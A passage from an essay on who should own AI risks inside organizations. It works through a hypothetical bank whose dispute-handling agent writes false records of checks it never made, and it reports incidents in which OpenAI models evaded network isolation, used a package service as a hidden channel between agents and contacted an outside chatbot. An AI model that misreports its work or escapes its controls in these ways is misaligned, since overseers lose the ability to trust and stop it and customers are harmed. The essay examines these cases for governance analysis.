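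Some evidence suggests that sorting by responsible party is difficult in general. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) built the list of 831 safety measures that the study of responses to AI incidents later used. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, they report that they tried arranging the measures by who designs, carries out or enforces them, but settled on a mixture of life-cycle stages and a division between technical measures and human behavior because it accommodated the most measures. They also found that "risk management" referred to different responsible parties in different documents. Only 35 of the 831 measures, or 4%, concerned board structure and executive accountability, so a company searching these documents would find much less about whom to put in charge than about what to do.

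### One owner for each system or use

An organization can list its AI systems instead of its risks and name one person to answer for each system. Whoever approves a system would normally choose its owner and could withhold approval until it has one. If a system has several uses, each use can have its own owner, as the OCC's November framework allows at American banks.

This works better for the card disputes than anything so far. The refused customer's complaint, the suspicious payments and the returned letter all concern the same agent, so they would all go to the same person. She could ask IT for the merchants' list without first knowing whether she was dealing with a privacy problem or a model problem, and she could restrict the agent that afternoon. She might not think to ask for the list, but she would have more reason to than anyone else at the bank.

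The difficulty is deciding what counts as one system. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write in *Who Governs the Machine?* that machine identities, the accounts and credentials that software uses to get into other systems, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. At a bank with 10,000 employees, that would be over 800,000. Many belong to ordinary software rather than AI agents, so the bank doesn't need an owner for each one, but this also means it couldn't simply assign owners from its IT department's list. A list of uses, such as "deciding card disputes", would be much shorter, and a person can understand a single use.

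Kurtz and Krawiecka also argue that most organizations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. That seems a little strong, since only 20% of the people in ISACA's poll answered "don't know" to a similar question, although those named by the others might not agree that they are responsible. Their point about chains of agents is more convincing. They call each handover of work from one agent to another a potential accountability gap, and a series of individually authorized steps can lead to a result that nobody approved. One model they describe records every handover as a separate relationship that others can verify, which would help an investigator reconstruct what happened. Somebody would still have to answer for the whole chain, and the owner of the use that started it is probably the sensible choice.

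System owners can also miss a problem that is spread across several systems. Suppose the bank uses one vendor's model in five agents with five owners, and each agent writes 60 false records a month. The bank has 300 altogether, but no owner has reached 100, just as compliance, fraud and privacy each fell short. A sixth person, responsible for the vendor's model wherever the bank uses it, could add up the figures. The risk team could also do this if each owner reported the event and not just its consequences.

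The inventory also has to be complete, because a list of systems, like a list of harms, omits whatever nobody entered. For example, if an employee connects an agent to the company's email without telling anyone, that use has no owner.

### A default owner for whatever is left

A company can make a senior executive, or its AI safety team if it has one, the owner of every AI risk that no other function has accepted. That owner can keep a risk or assign it to somebody else. This arrangement gives the residual category an owner and takes little to set up. At the appliance shop, the owner would just be the managing director.

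At the bank, the default owner would get the 20 false records a month that did no harm, since compliance, fraud and privacy have no reason to claim them. Those 20 are good evidence because they come from the same behavior as the other 180, and nobody has to separate them from a customer's complaint. But if the default owner receives only what others don't claim, he sees only the harmless tenth of the records and could reasonably decide to leave the problem alone. He also needs the right to look into risks that already have an owner, and those owners may resent that.

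Having a default owner can also give other departments less reason to accept risks that are hard to assign. The default owner could end up with a long list of problems in systems he has never used, and he would own them in name only. A company could limit this by requiring a written reason for each refusal, setting a deadline for passing risks on, and giving him a budget to pay other departments for the work.

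Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company has such an owner, as a dispute about OpenAI shows. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, concluded that no single team now had an overview of all these risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

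Both accounts have the work divided by subject, so they differ less than they seem to. If Jain is responsible for whatever the three subjects don't cover, OpenAI has a default owner. Deceptive model behavior is probably one such risk, since it isn't one of the three. The spokesperson said that the leaders report to Jain, which doesn't quite establish that Jain owns the risks none of them covers.

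### Drawing a map of who controls what

The remaining arrangement comes from the engineering of aircraft, power plants and other systems in which accidents often happen although no part has broken. System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats safety as a matter of control. Somebody or something gives commands, gets information back and adjusts. Accidents happen when the commands don't suit the situation. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) describes four steps:

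1. Define the losses to avoid and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with every controller, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives.
3. For each action, ask how it could be unsafe: if nobody takes it, if somebody takes it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long.
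4. Work out the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action, including wrong or missing feedback.

For the card disputes, the loss could be an honest customer's money, and the hazard could be a decision that nobody based on the records. The control structure would have at least five controllers.

| Controller | What it can do | What it goes by |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Open the records, decide the dispute | The merchants' records, when it opens them |
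| Disputes department | Restrict or stop the agent | The agent's log |
| Compliance | Order a refund or a review | Complaints, then the agent's log |
| IT | Block decisions until the merchants' system confirms a check | The list of opened records, if it looks |
| Developer | Retrain or withdraw the model | Reports from the bank |

In the third step, the analysts would find that the agent can close a dispute without opening the records, and that the department can fail to stop the agent when it should. In the fourth, they would ask how the department could make that mistake. The right-hand column shows how, since the department relies entirely on what the agent wrote.

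STPA doesn't name risk owners, so a company has to add that step itself. It could choose the controller with authority over the unsafe action and then supply whatever feedback that controller is missing. Here the disputes department would still be the owner, but IT would send it the list of opened records every morning. The department would then own the risk in practice as well as in name, and the bank wouldn't need to create a new department or decide whether the agent was deceiving anybody.

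In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried the method on a deceptive model. The scenario came from an existing sketch of a safety argument, in which an AI company uses an agent internally and wants to show that the agent won't leak sensitive information. Mylius drew the control structure, used it to list unsafe control actions and traced some of them back to scenarios that could produce them. The analysis found causal factors that a less structured method might have missed. Mylius suggests using STPA alongside capability thresholds and model tests, and thinks language models could do part of the work. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one hypothetical deployment analysed on paper. The analysis also looked for hazards rather than owners, so using the control structure to assign owners remains untried.

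The map can leave out connections that the people drawing it don't foresee. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the models wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the service as a message board and also reached the internet through it. Anyone drawing OpenAI's control structure in June would have included this service as a source of software, but could easily have missed that agents could use it to communicate.

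STPA also takes skilled people a lot of time, and a bank that adds a tool to its agent has to revise the diagram. The developer's part of the diagram will be mostly blank unless the contract requires the developer to fill it in. A company might reasonably do the full analysis for the few agents that can move money or delete records, and name an ordinary system owner for the rest.

### One owner or many

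These arrangements differ on whether one person should be in charge. Minard and Mellendorf (2026), in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, argue that no single person should be. They work for Crowe, a consultancy that sells help with AI governance, and they base their argument on how companies use AI. Customer service might run a chatbot that data scientists trained, engineers monitor and compliance governs. In their view, whichever of the four becomes "the owner" will lack knowledge the other three have, and will probably hold the responsibility only on paper.

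Another approach is to divide the duties among teams. The business unit answers for the system's performance and for whether its use is appropriate. The technology team handles testing and monitoring, compliance or legal handles regulation and fairness, and the risk team keeps the risk register and coordinates repairs. A responsibility matrix records who is responsible, who is accountable, whom to consult and whom to inform. Where a risk crosses from one team to another, the company also assigns responsibility for the handover.

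That last instruction is the weak point. Minard and Mellendorf write that the root cause of a failure is usually a handover that everyone assumed somebody else owned. They give no figures, but their claim fits the card disputes well. Comparing the agent's log with the merchants' list could count as checking performance, which is the business unit's job, or as testing, which is the technology team's. A careful company could assign that handover in advance if it thought of it, but nobody at the bank had. A single owner has an advantage here because her duty covers failures the matrix left out.

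Supporters of divided accountability can reasonably reply that a duty to deal with anything that goes wrong is hard to carry out. An owner who doesn't know that the merchants' system keeps a list won't ask for it, and others may also blame her for an accident she had no power to prevent. This is a strong objection to appointing one owner of "AI risk" for a whole company, because that person would have to understand hiring, lending, card disputes and any new system the marketing department buys.

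This objection applies much less to having one owner for each risk or each use. A responsibility matrix usually has one accountable person per row, so even the divided model contains many single owners. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much one person can own. "False records in card disputes" is small enough for one person to own with help from five departments, but "AI" is too large.

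Comments from a webinar for financial firms suggest the same thing. One participant said, "We have an AI committee, but no one wants to sign off on risk." Minard and Mellendorf, who collected the comments, attribute this reluctance to outdated organization charts. It could equally arise because committee members share the decision and each can wait for the others to sign off.

Both sides should be able to agree about stopping a system, where ownership matters most urgently. Minard and Mellendorf want companies to decide beforehand who can stop what, and under which conditions, such as a certain number of serious errors. They point out that governance is only for show if nobody has the authority to stop a system, and an obstacle if everybody does.

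On September 20, 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI used a gap in its environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but that it took two and a half hours to stop the job. The report doesn't explain the delay, which may have been technical. OpenAI now has a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. With that system, most of any future delay will be the time someone takes to find out that the decision is theirs, or to make it.

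### What bank supervisors ask for

Financial supervisors mostly favor naming senior people. Britain goes furthest, because its rules for senior managers make named executives personally accountable for their areas. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority applied this to models in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in force since May 2024, which requires a bank to identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for managing model risk. Model owners, developers and users keep their own duties, so each model has a system owner, with one executive above them all. The British definition of a model also allows for outputs that aren't numbers, so it covers an agent that writes letters more easily than the American guidance does.

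The principles apply only to banks permitted to calculate capital with their own models. The British supervisors also asked the industry whether AI needed anything more, and reported in October 2023 that most respondents thought existing governance, including the rules for senior managers, was sufficient. Firms that would have had to comply with a new rule had an interest in calling it unnecessary. Still, they may be right that another title wouldn't have helped. An executive responsible for model risk would learn about the disputes agent from reports, and at the bank those reports would have listed its accuracy as 99.5%.

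In the United States, the OCC's framework permits banks to name such people but does not require it. Neither country's supervisors specify who looks for a single fault behind several small problems in different departments.

### What OpenAI has described

OpenAI has published more than most developers about its internal decisions. Under its November document, a safety review examines the model and its safeguards before the model is used internally or released. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, may check the decisions at each stage, and that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

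The advisory group has limited power. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The board committee seems to have more independence, and its use of that independence is better evidence of working oversight than its formal role. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models.

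The written safety arguments that OpenAI proposed in September are less settled, since the company described full safety cases as an aspiration. Such a document has an owner only if somebody approves it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests one possible approach for models that can greatly speed up AI research. Before a company uses such a model internally, a governance board and an outside organization should both approve the argument that the model won't sabotage the company.

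OpenAI has a clear rule for disputes over whether to disclose an incident. Any employee can propose disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. The company also investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not anyone came to harm, which deals with warnings that fit no harm category. 日本時事新聞 describes no similar rule for deciding which team has to fix the underlying fault.

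OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but that its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. An agent that misreports its work to a bank fits none of these categories well. OpenAI's researchers would probably want to know about such an agent, but the published documents don't identify whose job it would be to deal with it.

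Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to assess its models and monitoring on site, and describes a procedure for resolving disputes. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. An evaluator can tell OpenAI that a model misleads its overseers but can't retrain the model, so the risk still needs an owner inside the company.

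### The teams that six companies have promised

On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dated commitments, most of which fit well into the four responsibilities of the European code.

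| Promise | Deadline | Closest responsibility in the European code |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Support and monitoring |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Assurance |
| Announce a plan for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | None in particular |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | None in particular |
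| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | Oversight |

Ownership is missing from the last column. The companies have promised to have people watch, check and review, but their published commitments don't include naming an executive who has to manage what those people find. Each company may already have such an executive, and those that follow the European code should. If a company has none, the new team could easily become the owner by default, because it will be the only group with "safety" in its name, and it might have no authority over the researchers who train the models.

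Stan also notes that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A team formed by December 31 would at least give customers somebody to write to. The team would learn of the false records at the bank only if the bank had compared the agent's log with the merchants' list, and the accord places no requirements on banks.
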